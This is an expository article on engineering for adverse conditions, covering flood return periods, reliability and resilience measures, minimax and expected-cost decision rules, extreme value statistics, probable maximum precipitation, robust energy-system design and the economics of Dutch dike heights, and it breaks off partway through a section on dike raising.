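# Designing engineered systems for adverse conditions: flood defences, power grids and AI-controlled systems

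## What it means to design for adverse conditions

Designing for adverse conditions means sizing a system for the worst conditions it has to survive, even though it will rarely meet them. A sea dike stands dry nearly all the time, and a power grid keeps spare capacity that it hardly uses on a mild afternoon. Engineers pay for this unused capacity because a single failure in a storm surge or a long cold spell can cost more than years of normal operation have saved. Flood defences and power grids are the classic cases, and vehicles and grid tools controlled by neural networks now raise the same problem.

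An adverse regime is a state of the environment or of the system itself in which loads, failures or dependencies differ markedly from typical ones. In a city-wide blackout, for example, traffic lights, pumps and phone masts stop together, although on an ordinary day their failures are largely unrelated. Engineers cannot build for every such regime at every severity, so they choose a design event, the specific adverse condition that the system must withstand, such as a flood of a certain height or the sudden loss of a large generator. Residual risk is the risk that remains after they have built to the design event. A National Academies glossary of levee terms states that residual risk is always present behind a levee, "because no levee is failsafe". Residual risk depends on the potential damage as well as the probability of flooding, so it grows when people build houses behind a levee, even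 if the levee itself does not change.

### What an average conceals

A system can perform well on average and still fail ruinously. *Reliability, Resiliency, Robustness, and Vulnerability Criteria for Water Resource Systems* (Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger, 1982) illustrates this with two records of a water system's performance over time. Each is the mirror image of the other about their common mean, so they have the same mean and the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Yet one record falls below the acceptable level twice and the other never does.

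Two reservoirs can have the same average supply and the same variance even though only one of them ever runs short. Suppose each supplies a town that needs 8 units of water a year. Over five years, the first delivers 11, 11, 11, 11 and 6 units, and the second delivers 9, 9, 9, 9 and 14. Both average 10 units with a variance of 4, but the first town runs short in the fifth year, after four years in which its reservoir looked better because it delivered more water.

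Hashimoto and colleagues also describe a river whose oxygen level is satisfactory 360 days a year, but whether the fish survive depends on the level during the other five.

This criticism applies to averages of observed performance. An average that weights the full harm of a rare disaster by its correct probability does take the disaster into account, and one of the decision rules below uses such an average. But a record of past performance often contains no disasters. If a ruinous flood has a 1% chance each year, about three-quarters of 30-year records will not include one.

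### Return periods over a lifetime

Engineers usually state the severity of a natural event by its return period, which is one divided by the probability that conditions exceed a certain level in a given year. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year. Such floods don't come at regular intervals, and a town can have two in consecutive years.

What matters to the owner of a house or a dike is the chance of at least one exceedance over the years they care about. If each year is independent of the others and the yearly chance stays the same, a flood with a return period of T years stays away for n years with probability (1 − 1/T)^n, and the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n. For a 100-year flood and 30 years, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency gives the same figure in FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?*, and notes that 30 years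 is the length of many mortgages. Other combinations follow from the same formula:

| Return period | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The formula can also be used to find the return period that corresponds to an acceptable risk. A designer who will accept only a 1% chance of exceedance in 50 years needs a design event with a return period of about 5,000 years. This may explain why some design standards look extravagant to people who read return periods as waiting times.

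Both assumptions can fail. In 1982, Hashimoto and colleagues noted that changes in climate or land use may alter the distribution of river flows, but thought it reasonable to assume a constant distribution over typical planning horizons. A warming climate makes that assumption harder to defend. The yearly probability is also an estimate, often from a record much shorter than the return period, and estimating the probability of rare events is difficult.

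The vocabulary has caused enough confusion that agencies have tried to replace it. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and assesses many American levees, lists "return period" and "[x]-year flood" as unacceptable in its reports. Its engineers are to write "1 percent chance exceedance flood" instead (*Key USACE Flood Risk Management Terms*, 2015). However, the older wording makes it easier for people to grasp that a 100-year flood is bigger than a 25-year flood, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Floods recurrence intervals and 100 year floods*.

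### Robustness, reliability and resilience

People often use "robustness", "reliability" and "resilience" interchangeably, but a system can have any one of them without the others. Robustness is the ability to withstand stated conditions and keep working. Reliability is how often the system works. Resilience is the ability to recover after a failure.

A claim of robustness is meaningful only with a stated limit on the disturbance. *Resilience by Design* (2026), on charging stations for heavy vehicles, defines robustness as acceptable performance under "bounded disturbance". For example, a dike that is robust to a four-metre surge may be useless against a five-metre one.

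Hashimoto and colleagues classify each possible state of a system as satisfactory or failed. They define reliability as the probability that the system is in a satisfactory state at a given time. Resilience is the probability that a failed system will be satisfactory again in the next period, which equals one divided by the average length of a failure. Suppose two pumping stations are each out of order for 10 days in 1,000. The first breaks down ten times, for a day each time, and the second breaks down once, for ten days. Both have a reliability of 0.99, but the first has a resilience of 1 and the second has a resilience of 0.1. This difference matters to the people downstream if the ten-day failure falls in a wet month.

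(Some engineers define reliability as the probability of no failure at all over a fixed period. By that measure, a dike that only a 100-year flood can defeat scores 0.99 over one year and 0.74 over thirty, so the period has to be stated along with the number.)

Hashimoto and colleagues added a measure called vulnerability, which is how bad a failure is likely to be. This matters because efforts to prevent failure can make the remaining failures worse. Levees that hold back small floods make people feel safe enough to build on the land behind them, so a large flood destroys more. Similarly, replacing many small, unreliable sewage works with one well-run regional plant makes breakdowns rarer, but each one releases far more untreated water in one place.

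When a DC-10 airliner lost its rear cargo door at high altitude, the cabin floor collapsed and severed the control cables. Commercial airlines concentrated on keeping the door shut, but a door came off anyway and many people died. In some military aircraft, engineers instead cut holes in the floor so that the pressure could equalise, and losing a door no longer wrecked the controls. Ecologists and water engineers call this second approach "safe-fail", as opposed to "fail-safe".

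*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues that failures are inevitable in tightly coupled infrastructure, so resilience is the better measure of a system's health. That seems right for a power cut that ends in an hour, but it is less convincing for a flood that drowns people, because repairing the dike quickly does not help them. *Contested logistics* (2025), a study of strategic highways and railways, more sensibly concludes that infrastructure needs both resistance to failure and the ability to recover, and that the two should complement each other.

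The boundaries between resilience, robustness and reliability vary between fields. The review *Energy Security and Resilience* (2025) collects several official definitions. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, defines resilience to include the ability to "withstand" degradation. A US advisory council on infrastructure lists robustness as a feature of resilience, and the British Cabinet Office lists reliability as a component of resilience.

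"Robust design" also has an established meaning in manufacturing that has little to do with storms or blackouts. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi developed a method under that name. In *Taguchi Method as a Robust Design Tool*, Hamzaçebi explains that its main purpose is to reduce the variability of a product's properties around their target value. A factory might use it to make nearly identical bolts despite small differences in steel and temperature. Such routine variation is a different problem from the extreme flood that a dike is designed to withstand, which may never come.

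### Three rules for choosing a design

Suppose a town must choose between a cheap, a medium and a strong flood wall before it knows whether the worst conditions in the wall's lifetime will be typical, severe or extreme. The table illustrates this choice with invented numbers. Each entry is the price of the wall plus the flood damage, in arbitrary units. The probabilities of typical, severe and extreme conditions are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

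| Wall | Typical | Severe | Extreme | Expected cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 110 | 410 | **23** | 410 | 210 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 250 | 52 | 250 | **50** |
| Strong | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | **200** | 190 |

The expected cost rule multiplies each cost by its probability and adds the results. For the cheap wall this gives 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 110 + 0.01 × 410 = 23, the lowest of the three, so the town builds the cheap wall.

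Minimax does not use the probabilities. The planner finds the worst cost of each option and chooses the one whose worst cost is smallest, which here is the strong wall at 200. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics in 1939 and developed it in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). When applied to benefits instead of costs, the same idea is called maximin.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best option for that scenario. The best costs in the three columns are 10, 50 and 200, so the regrets are 0, 60 and 210 for the cheap wall; 40, 0 and 50 for the medium wall; and 190, 150 and 0 for the strong wall. The town builds the medium wall because its largest regret, 50, is the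 smallest of the three.

Three defensible rules therefore lead to three different walls. Expected cost requires credible probabilities, and for some long-lived investments there may be none. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), Anderson and Zachary give the example of hydrogen heating in Britain, where the outcome depends on government action, technology and social attitudes. Expected cost also treats a loss of 410 as 41 times as bad as a loss of 10, which is wrong for a town that a loss of 410 would bankrupt. Economists can correct for this with a utility function that gives large losses extra weight, but Hashimoto and colleagues doubted that anyone could construct such a function reliably even for one decision maker, let alone for all the groups with a stake in a public project.

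Minimax avoids both problems, but it chooses the strong wall even when that wall has a higher expected cost. With the chance of severe conditions held at 9%, the chance of extreme conditions would have to exceed 75% before expected cost favoured the strong wall. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that the rule makes sense against an opponent who wants to hurt you, and that "no such motive can be ascribed to Nature". Sniedovich, who reviews the dispute in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, answers that the extra cost can be seen as an insurance premium against the worst case. That is a fair defence, but a premium can still be too high. In the table, moving from the cheap wall to the medium one adds 29 to the expected cost and reduces the worst outcome by 160. Moving from the medium wall to the strong one adds another 148 and reduces the worst outcome by only 50.

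Minimax has a stranger weakness. If the planner adds a fourth column for a flood that tops every wall and does 1,000 units of damage, the total costs in that column are 1,010, 1,050 and 1,200. Minimax now selects the cheap wall, because no wall reduces the damage in the worst case. Anderson and Zachary describe the general problem: one scenario in which every option does badly can settle the whole decision, even if the options barely differ in it. Minimax regret still selects the medium wall, with a largest regret of 50, because it compares each option with the best one in the same scenario, which cancels the shared loss. It has its own faults, chiefly that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. The choice of which conditions to include in the table may therefore influence the decision more than the choice of rule.

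Engineers and public agencies seldom follow one rule throughout. Sniedovich cites a compromise that Hodges and Lehmann suggested in 1952, in which a planner caps the worst case near its minimax level and then minimises the average within that cap. American flood planning also combines worst-case and probabilistic reasoning. A National Academies report of 2000 describes expected annual damage, a probability-weighted average, as the primary criterion for choosing projects, with the yearly probability of flooding as a supplement. The Corps of Engineers also has its planners report whether a project could contain specific historic floods, a test that needs no probabilities. For a levee to meet the requirements of the national flood insurance programme, the Corps wants at least a 90% chance that the 1% flood will not overtop it. This resembles worst-case design because the levee must withstand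 one specified flood, but probabilities determine both the size of that flood and how sure the engineers must be that the levee will contain it.

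## How the conditions to design for are chosen

Before a planner can apply any decision rule, someone has to decide how bad the conditions in the table may get. Engineers do this in four main ways. They take the worst event on record and add a margin, extrapolate statistically from records, estimate the most extreme event that is physically possible, or construct a scenario in which several bad things happen together.

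### The worst on record, plus a margin

The simplest method is to build somewhat higher than the highest flood on record. It needs little mathematics and is easy to defend in public because the flood really happened. But a town with a short or lucky record will build too low, and records are broken more often than people expect. If yearly maxima are independent and the climate is steady, every year in a series is equally likely to contain the highest value. The chance that the highest flood in the next m years exceeds the highest in the last n years is therefore m/(n + m). After a century of measurements, a wall with a 50-year life has a chance of 50/150, or one in three, of meeting a flood higher than any on record.

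The formula does not predict how much higher the next record will be, and the margin has to cover that difference. At Hoek van Holland on the Dutch coast, the highest surge (the height of the sea above the predicted tide) between 1887 and 2004 was 2.93 m, in February 1953. In *Improving 10⁴-year surge level estimates*, van den Brink, Können and colleagues (2004) calculated the surges in 1,569 years of simulated weather, and the highest was 3.68 m. A margin of half a metre above the 1953 surge would have been too small for the highest simulated surge.

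### Extrapolating from records

Extreme value statistics uses the events on record to estimate levels that nobody has yet seen. An engineer takes the highest water level of each year and fits a probability distribution to these maxima. The average of many independent quantities tends towards the familiar bell curve. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent quantities tends towards a different family, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

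F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here F(x) is the probability that the year's maximum is at or below x. The location μ sets where typical yearly maxima lie, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the probability falls at very high values. If ξ is negative, the yearly maximum cannot exceed μ − σ/ξ. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, in which extremely high values remain fairly plausible. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}, the Gumbel distribution.

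Setting F(x) to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the return level, the height with a return period of T years:

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

or, when ξ is zero, x_T = μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)].

The table works this out for an invented coast with a location of 2.0 m and a scale of 0.3 m.

| Shape | 100-year level | 10,000-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.11 m | 3.81 m | 5.00 m |
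| 0 | 3.38 m | 4.76 m | none |
| 0.1 | 3.75 m | 6.54 m | none |

Increasing the shape parameter from 0 to 0.1 raises the 100-year level by 37 cm and the 10,000-year level by almost 1.8 m. These two values are hard to tell apart with a century of data, because the parameter mainly affects the rarest events, and few of those occur in a century.

Real coasts have the same problem. *Understanding the detectability of potential changes to the 100-year peak storm surge* (2017) fits a shape parameter of 0.232 to the tide gauge data from the Battery in Manhattan, which gives a 100-year surge of 2.62 m, roughly what Hurricane Sandy produced in 2012. Setting the shape parameter to zero and leaving the other two parameters unchanged would reduce the surge to 1.88 m. *Trade-offs and synergies in managing coastal flood risk* (2020) compares estimates of the return period of Sandy's surge. One analysis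 put it at 1,570 years, another at 500 to 1,000 years, and a third set of parameters gave 130 years. Over the 50-year life of a sea wall, the chance of another such surge is 3% on the longest of these estimates and 32% on the shortest.

The extrapolation is longer in the Netherlands, where some sea defences must withstand a 10,000-year surge. From 117 years of measurements at Hoek van Holland, van den Brink and colleagues estimated that surge at 3.78 m, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.9 m to 6.44 m. The lower end is no higher than the 1953 surge. According to KNMI (2023), the national weather institute, Dutch assessments of flood protection now call for return periods of up to several million years, although the water-level records go back only 70 to 140 years.

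FEMA recommends the GEV method where records exceed 30 years, according to *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017). That threshold looks optimistic given the findings of *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017), which compares estimates from artificially shortened versions of a long record with those from the full record. Even the estimate of the 20-year level needed about 60 years of data to stabilise.

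Analysts can also use more of each year's data by taking every peak above a high threshold, rather than one maximum a year, and fitting a related distribution, the generalised Pareto, which has its own shape parameter. Another option is to use outside knowledge about plausible shapes. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) does this for four British tide gauges, and it narrows the confidence interval at the 10,000-year level by 2.5 m. *NORA-Surge* (2023), a reconstruction of surges in the North Sea and nearby waters, makes a stronger assumption by fitting a Gumbel distribution, which fixes the shape at zero. This is a modest risk for the 100-year levels it estimates but would be a large one at 10,000 years. The resulting narrow interval at 10,000 years would reflect the assumption more than the measurements.

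### When old records mislead

All of this assumes that yearly probabilities stay constant, which statisticians call stationarity. As the climate changes, old records describe conditions that no longer apply.

KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026) reports that four days of rain in the Texas towns of Uvalde and Sabinal in July 2026 ranked as a 1,000-year event in federal models, as did the rain behind the Guadalupe River flood a year earlier. Two such storms don't prove the models wrong, because Texas is large. If it had 50 places with independent weather, for example, a 1,000-year storm would strike one of them every 20 years on average. The revisions to the official estimates are stronger evidence. For decades, most Texan localities took their estimate of the 100-year storm from a 1961 atlas. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)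 replaced it in 2018, benchmark rainfall west of San Antonio rose by 30 to 40%. Scientists whom KEDT interviewed attribute the increase partly to warming, since warm air holds more moisture, and partly to better measurement of existing risk. In either case, a drain sized from the 1961 atlas is too small.

Statisticians can let the parameters of the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution change over time. If the location rises by half a metre in a century, every return level rises by the same amount. *Trade-offs and synergies in managing coastal flood risk* gives a case for New York in which the scale (the spread of yearly maxima) grows by only 6 cm in a century, yet this adds as much to the 100-year surge as a half-metre rise in the location. Such a small change in scale is easier to overlook because it is hard to detect in a noisy record.

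When flood probabilities change over time, "the 100-year level" depends on the date. Designers can respond by adding an allowance, extra height that keeps the expected number of floods at its historic rate as the sea rises. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) applies this idea to American tide gauges. NOAA's next rainfall atlas, Atlas 15, will have one volume for present conditions and another for projected ones. WaterISAC's *NOAA’s Atlas 15 Update Moving Ahead to Update US Precipitation Estimates* describes it as the first edition to account for future trends, through 2100.

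### An estimated physical maximum

For a dam above a city, American engineers have long designed for the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration, rather than for a return period. Engineers then use a model of the river basin, with assumptions about how wet the ground already is, to convert this rain into a probable maximum flood, the flow that would reach the dam hour by hour. NOAA's ordinary rainfall statistics could not replace the PMP because NOAA does not intend them for use beyond a return period of 1,000 years, as its *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization* explains.

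The method for estimating probable maximum precipitation (PMP) grew out of work by an Ohio flood-control agency after the Great Flood of 1913, and federal agencies standardised it in the 1940s. Meteorologists start with a catalogue of extreme storms and decide which could have struck the site, a step called storm transposition. They then multiply each storm's rainfall by the ratio of the most moisture the air could have held to the moisture it did hold. For example, if a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air containing 50 mm of water, and the maximum is 65 mm, the factor is 1.3 and the adjusted rainfall is 520 mm. In mountains they also multiply by the ratio of a fairly rare rainfall at the site, often the 100-year rainfall, to the same statistic where the storm occurred. The PMP is based on the largest results.

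*Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (National Academies, 2024) found problems at each step of this procedure. Neither physics nor statistics gives a compelling reason to think that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms have exceeded past PMP estimates. The moisture adjustment is a plausible safety factor but lacks a solid scientific basis. Transposition, usually the most important step, depends on judgement. PMP values across much of the eastern United States depend on how far meteorologists are willing to move one storm, which dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942. The area had no conventional rain gauge, so that figure comes from rain collected in a mason jar.

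The committee proposed to redefine the PMP as a depth of rain "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period". This replaces a supposed upper limit with a probability and allows the estimate to change with the climate. It also means that someone must decide how low the probability should be, a choice that was only implicit in the old definition. Existing PMP values correspond very roughly to yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, about two would fail every year, which the committee thought the public would not accept. The committee left the choice of probability to national guidance that federal and state agencies would develop with dam safety officials.

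In the long run, the committee wants to estimate these probabilities directly by simulating enough weather in climate models with a resolution of a kilometre or finer. Until then, agencies would improve the existing method with better storm catalogues, radar data and adjustments for warming. The plan is sensible, but the models are weakest at simulating small, short, violent storms. Such storms matter most in small catchments, and half of the high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 20 square kilometres.

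Progress since the study has been slow, so dam owners still work with the old estimates. US law requires NOAA to update them within six years of the report and at least every ten years after that, and to consider non-stationarity each time (FindLaw). NOAA said on its website that it would release the first new values by June 2030 if Congress fully funded the work. Kelly Mahoney, who leads the project, reported in October 2026 that its public library had grown to 40 storms, all from 1996 or later, while the Army Corps of Engineers works through the older catalogue. The first kilometre-scale simulations should be complete by early to mid 2027. Mahoney (2026) also notes in *Project Updates* that a support team's time on the project ended with the 2026 fiscal year. In late 2025 she had warned that the infrastructure-law money was expected to last only until September 2026 and that it was unclear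 what would replace it.

### Several bad things at once

Setting a design limit for each hazard separately can miss the most damaging events, in which harmful conditions combine. Researchers call these compound events. A storm can push the sea into a river mouth while its rain floods the same river, so the floodwater cannot drain. Severe cold raises demand for heating and can also freeze gas wells, so gas-fired power stations run short of fuel when demand for electricity is highest.

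The probability that adverse conditions will occur together depends on whether they share a cause. Suppose a damaging surge and a damaging river flood each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given year. If they are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of both in the same week is much smaller. But if 30% of damaging surges come from storms that also flood the river, the chance of both in the same year is 0.3%, or about once in 330 years. An engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the two probabilities would understate the risk by a factor of at least 30.

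Records of joint extremes are even shorter than records of single ones, so planners often construct a scenario instead of estimating a joint probability. Regulators sometimes prescribe one, such as the benchmark temperature events that American grid planners must study. A constructed scenario can easily become implausible. If planners combine the highest demand of the decade with the weakest wind and the darkest day, they may pay for capacity to meet conditions that could hardly occur together.

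Novosel (2026), in *Impact of Considering Artificial Worst-Case Scenarios Within Clustering Algorithms*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, constructs a milder worst case than the crude method of pairing the highest demand with the lowest wind. For example, if one hour has a demand of 100 and wind farms at 50% of capacity, and another has a demand of 60 and wind at 20%, the crude method pairs a demand of 100 with wind at 20%. The milder method finds the hour with the least wind relative to demand, here the second, and applies its ratio of one third to the peak demand, which gives wind at 33%. The constructed hour is still artificial, but its ratio of wind to demand is one that really occurred.

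### Searching for damaging weather

Energy planners build such artificial days because their models would otherwise take too long to solve. They group similar days and replace each group with one typical day. This averages away the rare days with high demand and little sun or wind, although those days largely determine how much capacity the system needs.

Adding the days of highest demand back by hand only partly solves the problem. The most damaging day may be the one with the largest gap between demand and supply, even if neither is at its extreme. That day also depends on the design, so the planner can't identify it before deciding what to build. Calm days threaten a system of wind turbines, while overcast days threaten one of solar panels.

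Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust energy system design via semi-infinite programming*, put the search for bad weather inside the design problem. In simplified form, it is:

minimise the cost of design x, subject to max over y of [min over z of gap(x, y, z)] ≤ 0

The gap is the largest shortfall of supply below demand at any time in the day. For a given design x and day y, the operator chooses z, such as when to charge batteries, to make the gap as small as possible. The maximum over y is the largest gap that remains on any day under the best operation, and the constraint requires it to be zero or less. The problem is "semi-infinite" because a finite number of design choices must satisfy a constraint for infinitely many possible days. The algorithm finds the cheapest design that meets the constraint on a short list of days, searches for the day on which that design leaves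 the largest gap, adds that day to the list and repeats. It stops when it finds no day with a shortfall.

The search covers every weighted mixture of historical days as well as the days themselves, and a small example shows why this can matter. Demand may lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, and supply must match it exactly. One type of generator costs 2 per unit of capacity. The other costs 1, but it must run at 20% of its capacity or more whenever it is on. A planner who checks only the extremes, 0 and 100, buys 100 units of the cheap type. This design fails at a demand of 15, which is below the generator's minimum of 20. The search instead finds a robust mix of 16.6 units of the expensive type and 83.4 of the cheap one. (If the system could dump surplus power, the difficulty would disappear.)

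Wedemeyer and colleagues also designed an electricity system for La Palma in the Canary Islands, using demand, wind and sunshine data from 2013 to 2019. Their design gets 92% of its electricity from wind and sun and has an average cost of €105.6 per megawatt-hour, compared with an actual average of €161.5 across the Canary Islands in 2021. This comparison overstates the new design's cost advantage, because the model leaves out the distribution network and breakdowns, while the present system keeps diesel generators in reserve.

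To make the search manageable, they compressed each day's 48 numbers into a few components that capture most of the variation. With too few components, the designs looked cheaper but fell short by several megawatts on real historical days. The shortfall almost vanished with around five components. The method still takes so much computing that it suits only small problems.

The La Palma example does not show that searching between historical days is worth this effort. Its operating problem is linear, so the worst day is always at a corner of the set of possible days, and each corner is a real historical day. The simpler method that Wedemeyer and colleagues used as their benchmark would have been enough. It tests each design against the historical days and adds the days on which the design fails to the conditions it must handle. The model also treats each day separately, so the search cannot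 find a windless week that slowly drains the batteries.

### Every worst case is a chosen one

None of these methods finds the worst case, because something worse is always conceivable. The history of the PMP shows that even an estimate called a maximum may not be one. The methods also depend on people's choices. Statisticians choose a family of curves, meteorologists decide how far a storm could have travelled, and the designers for La Palma chose seven years of weather. Different choices would have given different design events, but that doesn't make all choices equally good.

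Some engineers respond with heavier-tailed models, which assign higher probabilities to events more extreme than any on record. Klügel's *Developing A Robust Design Basis For Critical Infrastructures Against Extreme External Floods* combines heavy-tailed distributions with the mathematics of record-breaking to set flood protection for a nuclear power plant. This makes sense where a failure would be catastrophic. But the heavier tail is also a choice, and a wrong choice would be expensive. On the invented coast above, it would add almost 1.8 m to every dike built for the 10,000-year level.

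Longer records help to settle which tail is right. In *Using 18th century storm-surge data from the Dutch Coast*, Baart, Bakker and colleagues (2011) reconstructed surges from before regular measurements. For the Christmas flood of 1717, they estimated the shape of the beach before the storm from paintings and drawings of the village of Egmond aan Zee, which they aligned using its church tower. A surveyor's measurements from February 1718 showed the beach after the storm. They then ran an erosion model with different surges until it removed about the right amount of sand, which gave a water level of 3.1 m. For the storm of 1775, they used shells and bricks that a surge had left in the dunes, which another storm exposed in 2007. The pictures are imprecise, and the proportions of the church steeple vary noticeably between them. The method also assumes that 18th-century storms came from the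 same distribution as modern ones.

Simulated weather provides far more data than measurements do. Van den Brink and colleagues used 1,569 years of it from archived seasonal forecasts, which narrowed the confidence interval for the 10,000-year surge at Hoek van Holland from 3.52 m to 0.84 m. The best estimate hardly changed, rising from 3.78 to 3.96 m. However, the narrower interval reflects only the amount of data and does not account for errors in how the model simulates storms. *Uncertainties in extreme surge level estimates from observational records* (van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh, 2005) reports climate model results that suggested a separate population of rare, very intense storms, which a century of measurements could easily miss. The seasonal forecasts showed no sign of this population for return periods up to 1,000 years. If such storms exist, a 10,000-year wind speed extrapolated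 from a century of records is too low.

A margin against sudden failure depends less on accurate probabilities. Nuclear regulators worry about "cliff-edge effects", in which conditions slightly beyond the design event cause a disproportionate jump in damage, and they tightened their requirements after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. For example, a plant might keep all its emergency generators in a basement behind a flood wall. A rise in water level from 10 cm below the top of the wall to 10 cm above it can disable every generator, including the spares, in a common-cause failure. Engineers can look for such cliffs by raising the assumed water level in steps past the design event and noting where the damage jumps, without knowing how likely each level is. Moving one generator upstairs may cost less than adding another half metre of wall.

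## How flood defences are sized

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge flooded some 2,000 square kilometres of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Until then, Dutch engineers had raised dikes according to the highest water level known at each place (Expertise Network for Flood Protection, *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, 2016). After the flood, the government appointed the Delta Committee to find a better rule.

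*Dutch dikes, and risk hikes* (Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, 2004) compares the committee's three answers. At Hoek van Holland the sea had reached 3.85 m above Dutch datum, which is roughly mean sea level. If everything that contributed to the surge had peaked at the same moment that night, the sea would have reached about 5 m. From tide records, the committee estimated a yearly probability of about 1 in 10,000 that the sea would exceed 5 m. It also compared the cost of stronger dikes with the losses they would prevent in Central Holland, the most densely populated of the areas at risk. By this calculation, the best yearly probability of flooding was 1 in 125,000, which required a dike that could hold back 5.83 m of water.

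The economically optimal dike height was therefore above the worst surge that the committee thought the 1953 storm could have produced. The committee nevertheless recommended the 1 in 10,000 level, because it considered the cost-benefit figures very uncertain, expected dikes to have some strength left when the water rose above the design level, and thought that a real flood would do less than the maximum damage. The standard also specified a water level that dikes had to withstand safely, whereas the optimum was a probability of flooding. If a dike built to the 1 in 10,000 level survives most of the surges that exceed that level, the chance of a flood is much smaller than 1 in 10,000.

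The committee that set the Dutch standard justified it largely by weighing costs against damage. The standard is probably the best-known example of worst-case design, and its 5 m level does match the most adverse surge, but the committee set lower standards for areas with less to lose. A planner who considered only the worst case would have no reason to protect a city better than a village on the same coast. Later commissions derived the standards for river dikes from the committee's calculation for Central Holland.

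(Some accounts merge the two numbers. Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp, in *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*, give 1 in 10,000 as the result of the cost-benefit analysis. The committee's own inputs give 1 in 125,000.)

### The height at which a dike stops paying

The committee put the economic problem to the mathematician David van Dantzig. van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, considered a single polder, an area of low land surrounded by dikes. He defined a dike's height h as the water level at which it may break, which can be lower than its crest. In his simplest model, water below h does no damage and water above h destroys everything in the polder, a loss of D. The chance that the sea exceeds h in a given year is

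P(h) = exp[−(h − A)/B]

where A and B come from tide records. This is close to the upper tail of the Gumbel distribution. B measures how quickly high water levels become rare. The committee's value for Central Holland was 0.33 m, so every 76 cm of extra height made an exceedance ten times less likely.

Suppose each metre of dike costs I. The expected damage in a year is P(h)D, and a fund that earns interest at a rate r can pay that amount every year if it holds P(h)D/r. The total cost is therefore

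C(h) = I h + P(h) D / r

Raising the dike slightly costs I per metre and reduces the second term at a rate of P(h)D/(rB) per metre. While the dike is low the saving is larger than the cost, and as the dike rises the saving shrinks. The two are equal, and the total cost is lowest, when

P = I r B / D

Fixed costs, such as bringing in machinery, do not change this height. They only affect whether the project as a whole is worth doing.

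In this invented example, raising the dike costs €200 million per metre, B is 0.3 m, the interest rate is 3% and a flood would cause €20 billion of damage. The best flood probability is then 200 million × 0.03 × 0.3 / 20 billion, or about 1 in 11,000 a year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Best yearly probability | Change in dike height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 11,000 | – |
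| Damage twice as large | 1 in 22,000 | +0.21 m |
| Damage ten times as large | 1 in 111,000 | +0.69 m |
| Interest rate of 1.5% | 1 in 22,000 | +0.21 m |
| Cost per metre twice as high | 1 in 5,600 | −0.21 m |
| B of 0.4 m instead of 0.3 m | 1 in 8,300 | +0.82 m |

Doubling the damage halves the best probability of flooding but adds only 21 cm of dike, because each extra centimetre reduces the probability by the same percentage. The last row shows that if high water levels become rare slightly more slowly than the engineers thought, the best dike is 82 cm higher, even though the best probability of flooding is also slightly larger. An error in the tail of the surge distribution can therefore change the best height more than a tenfold error in the damage.

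TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists the inputs to the same formula: a cost of 40.1 million guilders per metre, damage of 24.2 billion guilders and an interest rate of 1.5% after allowing for growth. Going from the committee's 5 m to 5.83 m would have cost about 33 million guilders. If dikes failed as soon as the water passed their design level, the extra height would have avoided expected damage with a present value of about 148 million guilders. The lower standard therefore made economic sense only if the dikes could withstand water above their design level.

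Van Dantzig used a form of minimax to deal with uncertain inputs. He looked for the cheapest dike, assuming that the uncertain constants took their least favourable realistic values. These were high damage, fast-sinking dikes and a slow decline in the probability of high water. He also doubled the damage to allow for "ideal values", losses beyond the material ones. This gave a height of 6.73 m. He thought it pessimistic to assume the worst value for every constant at once, and suggested that roughly 6 m would be safe enough.

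### Economic growth and the timing of repairs

Van Dantzig knew that the Netherlands was getting richer and that its dikes were sinking relative to the sea, by perhaps 0.7 m a century. He proposed raising them periodically to restore the same probability of flooding each time. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called that solution "both incomplete and wrong". If the polder contains twice as much wealth at the second raising as at the first, the same added height prevents twice as much expected damage for roughly the same money, so it pays to build higher.

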